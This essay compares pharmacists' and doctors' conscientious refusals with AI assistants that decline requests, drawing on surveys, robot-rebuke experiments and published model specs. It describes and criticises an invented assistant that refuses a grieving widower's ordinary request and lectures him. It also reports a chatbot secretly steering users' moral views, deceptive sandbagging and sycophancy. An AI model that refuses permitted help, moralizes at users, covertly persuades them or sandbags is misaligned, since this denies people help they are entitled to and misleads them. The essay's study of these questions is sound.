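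"Encourage" is a mild word, and a doctor could encourage a patient kindly and at the patient's request. The invented pharmacist's "don't take this pill" is a much blunter way to do the same thing, so most of these doctors would probably have rejected it too. They were also more willing to steer patients on ordinary medical questions, where doctors know more than patients, than on moral ones, where medical training doesn't help much. Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative doctor, who argues with patients about values, would have been in the minority.

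These are doctors' opinions about good conduct, and doctors can be wrong about what patients want. The opinions also don't refute the rules on openness. ACOG asks for *prior* notice, although Rasinski and colleagues describe their result as at odds with its recommendations. A doctor could consistently think it sensible to publish an objection before a woman books an appointment, but unkind to announce it when she has just asked for an abortion.

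### Permitting disclosure and approving of it

In an earlier survey, doctors seem much more comfortable explaining their objections. UChicago Medicine's *Conscience, religion alter how doctors tell patients about options* (2007) describes a questionnaire that Farr Curlin and colleagues sent to 2,000 American physicians in all specialties. Of the 1,144 who replied, 63 per cent thought it ethical for a doctor to "plainly describe" to a patient why he or she objected to a requested procedure. (Curlin also worked on both studies of obstetricians and later wrote the book on conscience with Tollefsen.)

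The two results are compatible. Respondents in 2007 judged what a doctor may do, while participants in the experiment rated what a doctor had done. A person can think a doctor is entitled to say something and still wish he hadn't said it. The 2007 respondents also weren't asked whether saying nothing would have been better, which the experiment shows many obstetricians believed.

The figures also measure different things. In the experiment, respondents rated the whole refusal, and up to 30 per cent disapproved even when the doctor referred, perhaps because they thought an obstetrician shouldn't refuse abortions at all. The 51 per cent who approved of the disclosing doctor should therefore be compared with a baseline of 70 per cent, not 100. Approval with the disclosure was nearly three quarters of that baseline, which is no lower than the 63 per cent in the earlier survey. The comparison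 is rough, because the earlier survey covered every specialty and asked about objectionable procedures in general, while the experiment asked obstetricians about abortion.

The findings on religion are harder to reconcile. In 2007, religious doctors, especially Catholics and Protestants, were more likely than others to say that a doctor may describe an objection. In the experiment, highly religious obstetricians supported refusing to refer but did not support disclosure. Perhaps they wanted to be free to speak but thought it unwise with this patient. Either way, the result casts some doubt on the pharmacist's claim that silence would betray his faith, because the devout doctors in this survey seem to have worried more about taking part in an abortion than about keeping quiet.

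The earlier survey also helps explain why patients in real incidents so often hear a doctor's moral views and also lose access to what they asked for. Of the doctors surveyed, 86 per cent felt obliged to present all the options and 71 per cent felt obliged to refer the patient. But the groups most inclined to think it acceptable to explain their objections (men, religious doctors and those who themselves objected to a controversial practice) were also less inclined to accept either obligation. A doctor who tells a patient about a moral objection is therefore probably more likely than average to refuse to refer her.

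Primary care doctors also prefer referral over providing the treatment or refusing to accommodate the request. In a later national experiment, 896 of them judged how a colleague should respond to a request for a treatment he objected to. Fifty-seven per cent thought it appropriate to refer the patient, while only 15 per cent thought it appropriate to provide the treatment anyway. Among the most religious, 38 per cent supported refusing to accommodate the request, compared with 22 per cent of the least religious. These results do not cover what the doctor should say to the patient.

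### British pharmacists on the polite refusal

Surveys like these don't record the words a refuser would choose. The best source for those is *Pharmacists' perceptions of ethical conflict and professional guidance* (Fovargue and Neal, 2021), which reports interviews that two law professors held with 24 pharmacists in England and Scotland in 2018. Most of the pharmacists thought they should not impose their moral commitments on patients or share them, but several also thought a refuser could properly explain himself.

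One pharmacist, a man with less than ten years' experience, said it would be wrong to tell someone "you're a dirty so and so for even wanting this". He thought it would be fine to say that he morally disagreed with it, that the service was available in most places, and that the patient could ring the out-of-hours doctor or try the pharmacy 100 metres down the road. Most of the difficult cases lie between these two examples. Even his polite version is ambiguous, because "I morally disagree with this" could refer to his supplying the pill or to the patient's taking it.

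Another pharmacist said a patient shouldn't "go away thinking they've done something wrong". This is a strict standard, because a sensitive patient might think that even after a courteous disclosure.

Only one pharmacist described disclosing an objection to a patient. He usually said "today, we can't provide this service" and named somewhere that could, and most people accepted this without asking why. Once, he told a patient that the service went against what he stood for but that it was his duty to say who provided it, and the patient accepted that too. The pharmacist said he wouldn't have felt comfortable doing this earlier in his career, when he would simply have supplied the service. His usual wording is tactful, but "today" suggests that the service might be available there another day.

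The pharmacists disagreed about lying. One said she would tell the patient that she didn't have the medicine available that day, then ring another pharmacy to check that it had some. A colleague called that sort of excuse "the cheat's way out", though he wondered whether the motive mattered, since a pharmacist might lie to spare the patient or to make things easier for himself. A woman who hears the excuse gets her medicine without disapproval, which is roughly the aim of Ontario's rules, but she has been lied to by someone whose advice about drugs she needs to trust.

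Interviewees understood "impose", the word used in the British standard, in different ways. One pharmacist thought a pharmacist who refused a request imposed his views if he left the patient with nowhere else to go. Another thought making her feel stigmatised was enough. A third asked why pharmacists shouldn't impose values such as kindness, and a fourth asked whether refusing was itself a way of imposing. One compared himself to a builder whose customer wants enormous pillars on the front of the house. The builder may find them gaudy, but his job is to make sure they're safe.

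Part of the confusion comes from changes in the regulator's guidance. In 2010 the GPhC told pharmacists to be "open and honest about your reasons for not providing a service". A draft of its later guidance told them not to "imply or express disapproval or judgement of a person", which is a different instruction and clearer than "not impose". By 2018 some interviewees believed they now had to explain why they were referring a patient. Another complained that doctors could still say "this is my belief" and send the patient to somebody else, a freedom he thought pharmacists had lost.

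All this tells us more about what pharmacists consider decent than about what happens at counters. In the journal version, *UK pharmacists' experiences and perceptions of conflict*, Fovargue and Neal (2022) report that they recruited mainly through Twitter and personal contacts, and that few participants had experienced a conflict between conscience and their job. Pharmacists who scold customers about contraception are also unlikely to volunteer for an interview about professional ethics.

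### How often refusers try to change the patient's mind

McLeod noted that nobody knew how common browbeating was, and there is still no good figure for pharmacists. For doctors, *Conscientious objection to abortion, the law and its implementation in Victoria, Australia* cites a study by Holt and colleagues in which 14 per cent of US primary care physicians routinely tried to dissuade women from having an abortion. Such attempts are therefore not rare, but some of these doctors may have made them gently or on medical grounds, so the share who lecture could be much smaller.

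The same research team, led by Louise Keogh, interviewed 19 abortion experts in the Australian state of Victoria, where the law requires objecting doctors to refer. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the experts said most doctors didn't let their beliefs affect patients, but every expert knew of some who did. Some doctors had failed to refer women, or had tried to delay them or make them feel guilty. Pursuit's *When women's rights collide with doctors* notes that these experts often deal with the consequences when a doctor misuses the law. They therefore know a lot about bad refusals, but a woman whose doctor declined politely and referred her to a colleague would have had no reason to mention it to them.

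In a newer study, *How Are Healthcare Providers Conscientiously Objecting to Abortion in Australia?*, Merner, Haining and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts from a wider group. They interviewed 41 people, including 12 health workers who provided abortion care and four who objected to it. Staff at pregnancy support services said that GPs commonly answered a request for an abortion by saying that they didn't agree with abortion and wouldn't help. Stating the disagreement is close to a disclosure, which many Australian abortion laws require, but in these reports it came with a refusal that left the woman without help, as it did for Megan Kelly in Illinois.

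Other objectors in the same study behaved differently. A GP in New South Wales wouldn't prescribe abortion pills for religious reasons but helped patients get whatever care they needed. A GP in Western Australia who refused even to refer patients said milder colleagues might tell a patient that they wanted nothing to do with the abortion, but "I appreciate that it's your decision". The researchers, who all identify as pro-choice, say that their stated aim of improving access to abortion put some objectors off taking part. They had trouble recruiting objectors, so much of what they report about them comes from people who disagree with objectors.

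### Feeling judged when nobody refuses

Studies of women seeking emergency contraception suggest that patients can feel judged even when a professional doesn't criticise them, so a rule against criticism would solve only part of the problem.

In *Staff and Users' Experiences of Pharmacy-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services*, a British interview study, a woman in her late twenties described "a feeling of judgement" from the people behind her in the queue as she asked for the morning-after pill. Another avoided her family's usual pharmacy for fear of what the staff would think. She had needed emergency contraception repeatedly while waiting to have a coil fitted, and wanted the interviewer to know she hadn't been careless. Nobody in these accounts turned either woman away, but both had arrived expecting disapproval, which supports McLeod's claim that a refuser adds to an existing stigma.

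Teenagers report the same worry. *Contraception and abortion information and care in community pharmacy for adolescents*, a systematic review, found that embarrassment and a sense of being judged put them off using pharmacy services again. Staff made this worse by speaking loudly, being dismissive or asking intrusive questions unrelated to supplying the pill. Staff can do all of these things without giving a moral lecture or even holding a moral opinion.

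For *Exploring the Availability of Emergency Contraception in New Brunswick Pharmacies*, a woman posing as a customer phoned pharmacies in the Canadian province to ask for the drug. The researchers looked for judgement in what staff said as well as in how callers felt. They classed 29 of the calls, or 14 per cent, as both judgmental and uncomfortable. In about a quarter of calls, staff asked personal questions, a few of them about the caller's name or her boyfriend's.

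One of those 29 calls shows how hard it is to separate judgement from advice. When the caller said that she didn't take oral contraceptives, a pharmacist told her, in an abrasive tone, that some people want emergency contraception "on a regular basis" but that it is "kind of hard on the system". The words alone are a health warning, and may have been a sincere mistake of the kind Cantor and Baum reported. Ontario's standard and the GMC's guidance would both be hard to apply to a remark like this, because the pharmacist conveyed most of the disapproval through tone of voice.

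British pharmacies did better in a small study by Glasier, Baraitser and colleagues (2020), *Emergency contraception from the pharmacy 20 years on*. Volunteers made 55 visits to 30 pharmacies in Edinburgh, Dundee and London, where they asked for emergency contraception and wrote down what happened. Eighteen accounts included praise for the pharmacist's manner, such as "non-judgemental and understanding". The researchers counted only six accounts as at all negative, and the complaints in those were about hurried consultations, long waits and being overheard. These pharmacies had joined a clinical trial and knew that mystery shoppers would come, so they were probably better than average.

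Eleven of the shoppers nevertheless left without the pill because the pharmacy had none in stock or no trained pharmacist on duty. Nothing suggests that anyone was hiding a moral objection. But if a pharmacist had been, the shopper would have recorded a supply problem, and a real customer would have assumed one too. Studies of this kind can detect a rude refusal but not a well-disguised one, so they can't show how patients fare under a rule of silence.

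### The comparison still to be made

None of these studies compares how patients react to silent, disclosing and lecturing refusals when they get the medicine in all three cases. The women who felt judged were mostly dealing with willing suppliers, and the people who rated refusals were doctors.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to design, and researchers have already compared users' reactions to differently worded refusals by AI assistants. Each volunteer could watch one of the six versions of the invented pharmacy counter scene, all filmed with the same actors and the same colleague arriving after ten minutes. Volunteers could then say how humiliated they would feel, whether they would believe this pharmacist's warning about nausea, and whether they would come back. Their answers would test the arguments about self-image, trust and deterrence, which depend on how a lecture affects people,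 but not the argument about standing.

To choose between Ontario's rule and Australia's, the researchers would also have to tell the volunteers who saw the bare refusal what the pharmacist's reason had been, and ask whether they would rather have known at the time. If most said no, regulators would have a good argument for silence about the reason unless the patient asks. If most felt deceived, the case for disclosure would be much stronger than it is now. Outside Ontario, pharmacies could also test the two polite versions on real customers.

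## Deciding which conclusions carry over to AI assistants

AI assistants also decline requests that people can easily satisfy elsewhere. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its assistant Claude to take "the stance of a transparent conscientious objector" when it won't help.

Suppose a man's wife died on Tuesday, and he wants the photographs on her phone for the funeral. He asks an assistant how to get into his wife's locked phone, without mentioning that she has died. The assistant declines and adds, "Going through your wife's phone is a betrayal of her trust. If you have doubts about your marriage, talk to her." A few minutes later he finds what he needs on the phone maker's website.

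This is an ethics-based refusal, in which an AI declines on the grounds that the request is wrong, harmful or illegal, rather than citing a rule or an inability. The AI adds a short moral lecture, and the user still has access to what they asked for, as the woman at the pharmacy counter did. The parallel is limited because pharmacists' conscientious objections concern a lawful and accepted service, while assistants also refuse plainly criminal requests. The comparison is most useful for requests like the widower's, which many people make for innocent reasons.

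### Whether there is a conscience to protect

The pharmacist's best reason for refusing is his moral integrity, but nobody knows whether an assistant has any commitments to betray. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has any moral status, yet tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. Abiri writes that we usually reserve this licence to refuse for soldiers, doctors and pharmacists, "whose conscience we believe deserves respect". The essay doesn't develop the comparison with medicine because it is mainly about who should choose an AI's values.

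The computer scientists Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, use the term "conscientious objection" for a machine that won't write and send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. But they aren't trying to protect the machine's integrity. They treat machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they would let a user override a moral refusal after some discussion, provided the user understands which norm is at stake and accepts liability. Nobody would let a customer override a pharmacist's conscience by signing a form. The rule is also a poor fit for their own example, since the people who receive the phishing emails haven't accepted anything. (Slavkovik and colleagues do rule out overrides when a command would endanger bystanders.)

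Whether the assistant has a conscience matters little to the user. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside the question of whether an AI system is a moral agent and asks whether its conduct is consistently acceptable. By that test, refusing to unlock a phone can be right because it protects the phone's owner. If Claude had a conscience, it would be in the same position as the pharmacist, whose integrity entitles him to decline a request but not to lecture the person making it.

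Uncertainty about whether an assistant has an inner life affects how it should word a disclosure. When a pharmacist says "I have a moral objection to supplying this", he is reporting something about himself. An assistant that says the same may be claiming an inner life it doesn't have. It can avoid that problem by saying "I don't help with getting into other people's phones", which still shows that the refusal is a choice. A user who reads "I can't" may conclude that the task is impossible and give up, so the case for candour is at least as strong for assistants as for pharmacists.

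How much an assistant should explain is less clear. Slavkovik and colleagues think that a machine's refusal is meaningless unless the machine can justify it, but Anthropic lets Claude keep its reasons to itself as long as it is open about not helping.

### Easy to leave, but everywhere

The pharmacist's lecture was objectionable partly because the woman had to stand there and listen. The widower can close the chat window, has nobody queuing behind him, and doesn't have to look receptive to get what he came for.

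He can also try another assistant, and a willing one is often easy to find. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break a moral principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, "with little reflection on the moral dimension".

Some users are less free to switch assistants. An employer may approve only one, and a frail person may depend on a talking care robot. The argument from unequal power still has much of its original force for these users, but it is weak for most people.

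An AI assistant's reach makes up for some of that weakness. A pharmacist who lectures reaches the customers of one shop, and the pharmacist across the road may hold the opposite view. An assistant that scolds people will scold everyone who makes a similar request. NeJaime and Siegel thought moral condemnation did more damage when a large movement repeated it, and a popular assistant can repeat it to many people without a movement behind it.

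*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and reports an experiment on how far a chatbot can change people's moral views. Fifty-three people, mostly in their early twenties, rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions.

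When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, average ratings on the nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings in the control condition barely changed. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the persuasion.

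The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers say they checked for this drift and ruled it out as the explanation. Two disapproving sentences attached to a refusal probably also have a weaker effect than a conversation designed to persuade. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that an assistant's moral tone could influence what large numbers of people think is wrong.

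That complaint is about how much influence one company has. The widower can't make it on his own behalf, since nobody has trapped him or changed his mind. The complaint also applies to leniency, because an assistant that helps with anything could loosen people's standards just as widely.

### Standing to blame

"Mind your own business" is as good an answer to the assistant as it was to the pharmacist, since the widower's marriage is no concern of a machine he has just consulted about a phone. "Who are you to talk?" is harder to apply. The assistant has never read a spouse's messages, so it isn't a hypocrite. But it has never had a spouse to betray either. The argument that it lacks standing might run like this:

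1. To blame someone is to hold them to standards that the blamer must also answer to.
2. An assistant doesn't answer for its conduct as a person does. It can't make amends or lose a friend over what it said.
3. So an assistant has no standing to blame a person.

Some work on related questions supports the second premise. *Who is responsible?* (2025), which is about blame for robots' mistakes, quotes a philosopher's remark that robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best". In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots echo what people say when they apologize, and are probably not the kind of agents that can take responsibility or express remorse. If the widower explained his situation, the assistant would no doubt say it was sorry for its assumption. If Magnus and colleagues are right, this wouldn't be an apology, and it is hard to see how something that can't apologize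 could be in a position to blame.

Both premises are open to challenge. Some philosophers argue that an AI system can show ill will, or a lack of good will, through its actions and can therefore be blameworthy. If they are right, a future assistant might have standing. Against the first premise, many people accept moral advice about marriage from a celibate priest, who will never face the same temptations. Macalester Bell, who doubts that standing matters even between people, could say that a true criticism is worth hearing whatever produced it.

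The lecture is hard to defend whether or not an AI assistant can blame people. If it can, it is badly placed to blame the man it tells that he is betraying his wife. If it can't, a defender might say that the lecture is only text and wrongs nobody, like a shop sign saying that theft is a crime. But the sign isn't directed at a particular customer, and the lecture is directed at this man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Zimmerman's view that to blame a man is to judge that there is a "debit" in his moral ledger. The man will take the lecture as that sort of judgement even if he knows that a machine wrote it, so the assistant has presented him with a judgement that nobody made.

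### Rebuking someone it cannot see

The pharmacist knew little about the woman, but he could at least see her and read her prescription. An assistant may have only one line of text to go on. A rebuke needs better evidence than a refusal does, so the argument against lecturing someone you know little about is much stronger for an assistant.

When an assistant refuses a request, it is in effect refusing everyone who types roughly the same words. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who ask how to open a spouse's phone are stalkers. A developer might reasonably have the assistant refuse all 100, judging that the danger to five victims outweighs the inconvenience to the other 95 people. But a rebuke is a claim about the person reading it, and rebuking all 100 for stalking would falsely accuse 95 of them.

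A refusal may be a mistake even without a rebuke. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The paper also describes people who break the letter of a rule but not its spirit, such as a doctor who exceeds the recommended dose because a patient's rare genetic condition makes the standard dose ineffective. An assistant that lectured this doctor on following guidelines would be rude and also wrong about medicine. Another example is a pacifist nurse who refuses to join a military triage exercise. If she asked an assistant to help her get out of it and it lectured her on duty, it would be rebuking her for following her conscience.

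An assistant can often avoid the problem by asking a question. "Whose phone is it?" is not an accusation, and the widower can answer it without a queue of strangers listening. But he could lie, so his answer may not be enough to justify helping him. If it isn't, the assistant can decline and still give him something useful. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* distinguishes replies that only offer other help from replies that provide it, and the assistant could provide it here by explaining how relatives contact the phone's maker after a death.

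If a user writes that he wants to read his ex-wife's messages so that he can frighten her, the assistant doesn't have to guess his purpose. It can tell him that it won't help him frighten her, and he has little reason to complain that it misjudged him.

### Whose judgement it is

When the pharmacist says that contraception is wrong, the opinion is plainly his. When an assistant says so, the opinion might belong to the model, the company or nobody. This matters because, as the philosopher Guido Löhr explains in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, someone who makes a statement becomes answerable to the person they are talking to. A friend who wrongly tells you that a film starts at eight owes you an apology or an excuse, but it isn't clear who, if anyone, owes you one when a chatbot makes the same mistake.

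One common answer is that the chatbot acts as a proxy for its owner. Löhr rejects this and would rather broaden the idea of responsibility to include the chatbot than conclude that it isn't really speaking. The widower's case is worse than a missed film because he was insulted and somebody owes him an apology.

For deciding what assistants should say, the company is the best candidate because it can change the wording. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and write that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, even though they can't perfectly control what chatbots say, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use them. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*,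 the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr adds that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to avoid responsibility.

It may be that nobody at the company wrote or approved the line about betrayal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that refusals reflect values that systems have learned as well as values that developers programmed into them. But a pharmacy chain that knew its staff were insulting customers and did nothing couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't written the insults.

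The phrase "company policy" was misleading at Luke Vander Bleek's Illinois pharmacies, but from an assistant it would be close to the literal truth.

This weakens one defence of moral speech. The pharmacist could ask for tolerance as one person with unpopular convictions, but a widely used assistant passes on a company's choices. Abiri writes that, under the constitution, "Anthropic decides" what Claude's values are. In 2023 the company invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI, and the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. Somebody has to decide what an assistant will refuse to do, but that doesn't mean the company must also tell users what to think of themselves.

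### The case for a robot that rebukes

Some researchers believe that machines should sometimes express moral disapproval. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) worried that a robot that politely refused a flagrantly immoral command might seem to condone it. They expected people to prefer a refusal whose harshness matched the seriousness of the request.

Fifty-eight Americans watched videos of a robot teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is any money in the absent student's wallet. The robot responds with a pointed question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four combinations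 of request and response, in varying orders, and rated the robot after each one.

| Request | Pointed question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right | Much too harsh, and the robot became less likeable |
| A look in the wallet | Slightly too soft, with no clear loss of likeability | About right |

There was overwhelming evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, but only weak evidence for the other three judgements of harshness. Because only the undeserved rebuke clearly made the robot less likeable, Jackson and colleagues advise designers to risk being too gentle rather than too harsh.

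The results give some support to rebuking people for serious wrongs. But the participants were onlookers, not the target of the rebuke, and they knew exactly what the student wanted and whose wallet it was. The robot also had the facts right, whereas the assistant was mistaken about the widower. Both of the robot's responses expressed disapproval, so the experiment can't show how either would compare with a plain "I won't do that."

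The following year Williams, Jackson and Wen joined the ethicist Qin Zhu in making a philosophical case for rebukes. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu et al., 2020) starts from earlier experiments in which a person orders a robot to destroy a computer in a room containing two, and the robot asks which one. After reading or watching this exchange, participants thought destroying the computer was more acceptable than they had before. They had apparently taken the robot's neutral question as a sign that nothing was wrong with the order.

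They then turn to Confucian ethics, in which people's duties depend on their roles. A good friend should object when you are doing wrong, even if that is impolite. With practice, the shame you feel can grow into the virtue of righteousness. The best time to blame someone is before they act, and a robot that has just received an order is well placed to do so. Eventually, people should learn to examine their own conduct without the robot.

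The argument applies an idea like Aquinas's fraternal correction to machines, and it has similar limits. Zhu and colleagues endorse the Confucian advice to blame a friend only when it is likely to make the friend reflect. They also think that the robot must be able to model what people know and feel, and that we owe less moral concern to strangers than to those close to us. A companion robot that had lived with someone for years might meet these conditions, but a general-purpose assistant answering a stranger's question about a phone rarely does.

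The computer experiments don't show that rebukes are needed either. Once a robot plainly refuses to destroy the computer, it no longer seems to approve of destroying it. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, how wrong participants thought each request was depended on the request itself, and the rebuke changed their views no more than the question did.

In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* (2023), the philosopher Alexis Elder replied with evidence from education. Students revised their essays more when they thought the criticism came from an automated reader rather than a teacher. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on and improved more later, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassment. Elder doesn't rule out rebukes from robots, and suggests that a simple, cartoonish robot might let people explore their own shame at a safe distance. But shame helps only within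 a narrow range, and it easily makes people defensive.

Elder cites research suggesting that some older people prefer a robot's help with washing and using the toilet because they feel less embarrassed. People likewise bring AI assistants questions they wouldn't want to ask at a pharmacy counter. An assistant that scolds them may lose that advantage, which strengthens the argument from deterrence.

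Later work has mostly been about wording. Jackson, Williams and Smith's *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (2020) examined gender, which affects what people consider polite. Briggs, Williams and colleagues' *Why and how robots should say 'no'* (2021) reviewed the factors that should guide how a robot phrases a refusal. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), reactions to AI refusals vary with both tone and content, but few researchers have studied refusals tailored to a particular field, such as pharmacy. Both Zhu and colleagues and Elder acknowledge that the claim that rebukes improve people's character over time remains a hypothesis.

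The best argument for rebuke is that it guards against sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or sound advice. If a man describes his plan to deceive a business partner and asks whether it is fair, the assistant should tell him it isn't. Likewise, the pharmacist could give his moral opinion when the woman asked for it. But an assistant can answer moral questions honestly without volunteering a moral opinion about a locked phone.

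### What transfers, what does not and what is disputed

Several conclusions about the pharmacist also hold for an assistant:

- It shouldn't lecture a user who hasn't asked for its moral opinion. The argument from ignorance is stronger than it was at the counter, and the complaint about meddling is at least as strong.
- It shouldn't accuse or demean anyone without evidence, however serious the request might be in other hands.
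- It should make clear that it is declining, so that nobody mistakes a choice for an inability.
- It may give a moral judgement when the user asks for one.

Other arguments mostly fail to transfer:

- Users can usually leave, and nobody overhears, so the objection to lecturing a captive audience applies mainly to people who depend on a single assistant.
- The plea for tolerance of one person's convictions doesn't fit a product that repeats a company's values to millions of people.

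The remaining questions are disputed:

- Nobody knows whether an assistant has any moral integrity to protect.
- Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have standing to blame, and about whether the machine itself or its maker answers for what it says.
- It isn't settled whether an assistant must give a reason for every refusal.
- A rebuke from a machine that knows someone well might help that person, and too much neutrality might weaken moral norms, but the evidence so far comes mainly from short experiments with robots.

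## Setting rules for how an AI assistant declines

No licensing body governs how an AI assistant speaks to the widower, so the closest equivalent to a professional code is the guidance its developer has written. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* describing how its GPT models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both companies want their assistants to decline some requests without lecturing, but they differ on how users should learn the reasons for a refusal.

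Anthropic writes the constitution primarily for Claude, as Askell and colleagues explain, and uses it in training. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, so that employees, users and critics can argue about what the models should do. Neither company promises that its models will always follow its document, though *SpecEval* (2025) found OpenAI's models relatively good at avoiding judgemental refusals.

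### How the rules against preaching developed

Anthropic's first constitution, in 2023, was a list of short principles that a model used during training to choose between draft answers. The company noticed that this training sometimes made the model judgemental, so it added principles that favoured less harmful answers but discouraged preachy or condemnatory ones.

Other companies worried that their models were avoiding difficult subjects altogether. Varnham O'Regan and Huang reported in *Meta Wants Llama 3 to Handle Contentious Questions* that Meta wanted its next model to cope better with such questions. At the time, Google faced a backlash over historically inaccurate answers from its Gemini chatbot.

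OpenAI published its first *Model Spec* in May 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the Spec's default behaviours, which include "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The full text asked for refusals that were about one sentence long and never preachy. An assistant following it would have told the widower only that it couldn't help.

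"Don't try to change anyone's mind" is too broad, however. If a woman writes that she has had four glasses of wine, feels fine to drive and wants the quickest route home, an assistant should try to change her mind. OpenAI narrowed the rule in the next major version of its Model Spec, in 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* warns against steering users in pursuit of an agenda but asks for critical feedback when appropriate.

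Companies also shape tone through the people who rate their models' answers. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked training documents for contractors working on Google and Meta projects. The contractors had to flag, and sometimes rewrite, answers with a lecturing or nudging tone, including answers on sensitive subjects. One Google project, codenamed Mint, gave contractors sample responses to avoid. According to Business Insider, the companies hoped friendlier chatbots would increase engagement.

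Users' dislike of lectures is a risky reason for a company to remove them, because it is equally a reason to cut any other criticism users dislike, including criticism they need. The arguments from standing and ignorance don't have this effect, since they count against accusing the widower of betrayal but not against telling the woman that she shouldn't drive.

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in August 2025. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The person may be planning a display, doing homework or building a bomb. The older method trained the model either to answer or to refuse, so its response depended on a guess about the person's purpose. The new method trains the model to keep its answer safe, which may mean giving general information and leaving out the details a bomb-maker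 would need.

An assistant can assess its own answer more reliably than a stranger's motives, and it can leave out a wiring diagram without thinking badly of the user.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for now

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's guiding principles with a long document that explains the company's thinking. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) called the earlier version a simple list. In the new document, Askell and colleagues list familiar failures of an over-cautious assistant, including moralizing when nobody asked, adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. The assistant that told the widower he was betraying his wife did at least two of these things.

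Claude must be open about not helping, even when it doesn't give its reasons, and the same applies when it helps only in part. A passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) forbids "deceptively sandbagging", or deliberately giving a worse answer while implying it is the best Claude can do. A pharmacist doing this would hand over half the prescribed tablets and let the patient think she had them all. Businesses that build products on Claude can narrow what it will discuss, but it should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

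Anthropic also wants Claude's conscientious objection to aim at not taking part in the act, rather than at steering what happens next. This is close to Wicclair's distinction between objectors and obstructors. Lawfare points out that Claude may refuse even Anthropic's own instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical. But telling the widower "If you have doubts about your marriage, talk to her" goes beyond declining to take part, because it tries to steer him.

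Of the three approaches in the professional codes, the GMC's disclosure without judgement is the closest to the constitution's. Like a British doctor, Claude must make clear that it isn't providing the service, doesn't have to give the reason, and shouldn't judge the person. The GMC asks doctors to do more to help the person find someone else.

OpenAI's position is harder to determine because the company rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version is built around five values and drops most of the style rules.

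Two of the five values apply to refusals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", while care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Either value could guide a model not to scold the widower. They would be less help in deciding how much to disclose, because professional norms such as Ontario's and Australia's conflict on that point.

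Broad values are also harder to enforce than narrow rules. In 2001, British pharmacists had a clear instruction not to condemn or criticise the patient, which was later replaced by a vaguer one about not imposing their beliefs. Seven months before its own rewrite, OpenAI argued that publishing its aims lets people judge whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. With most of the style rules gone, a user who wants to complain about a moral lecture has fewer rules to cite.

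The rewrite does deal with disagreement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that he might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he'll eventually want as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people that they are being idiots, and then letting them be idiots.

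On reasons, OpenAI comes closest to the openness model, mainly by publishing its *Model Spec*. The 2025 version commits the company to transparency about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves this group of commitments unchanged. Publishing the Spec works like a clinic's website that lists what its doctors won't do, and it has the same weakness, since hardly anyone who wants help with a phone will have read it first.

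### The tobacco company

OpenAI illustrates a non-judgemental answer with a request for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. In the good answer, the assistant starts on the plan, whereas in the bad one it insists on "addressing ethical concerns" first and lists ethical questions for the user to consider.

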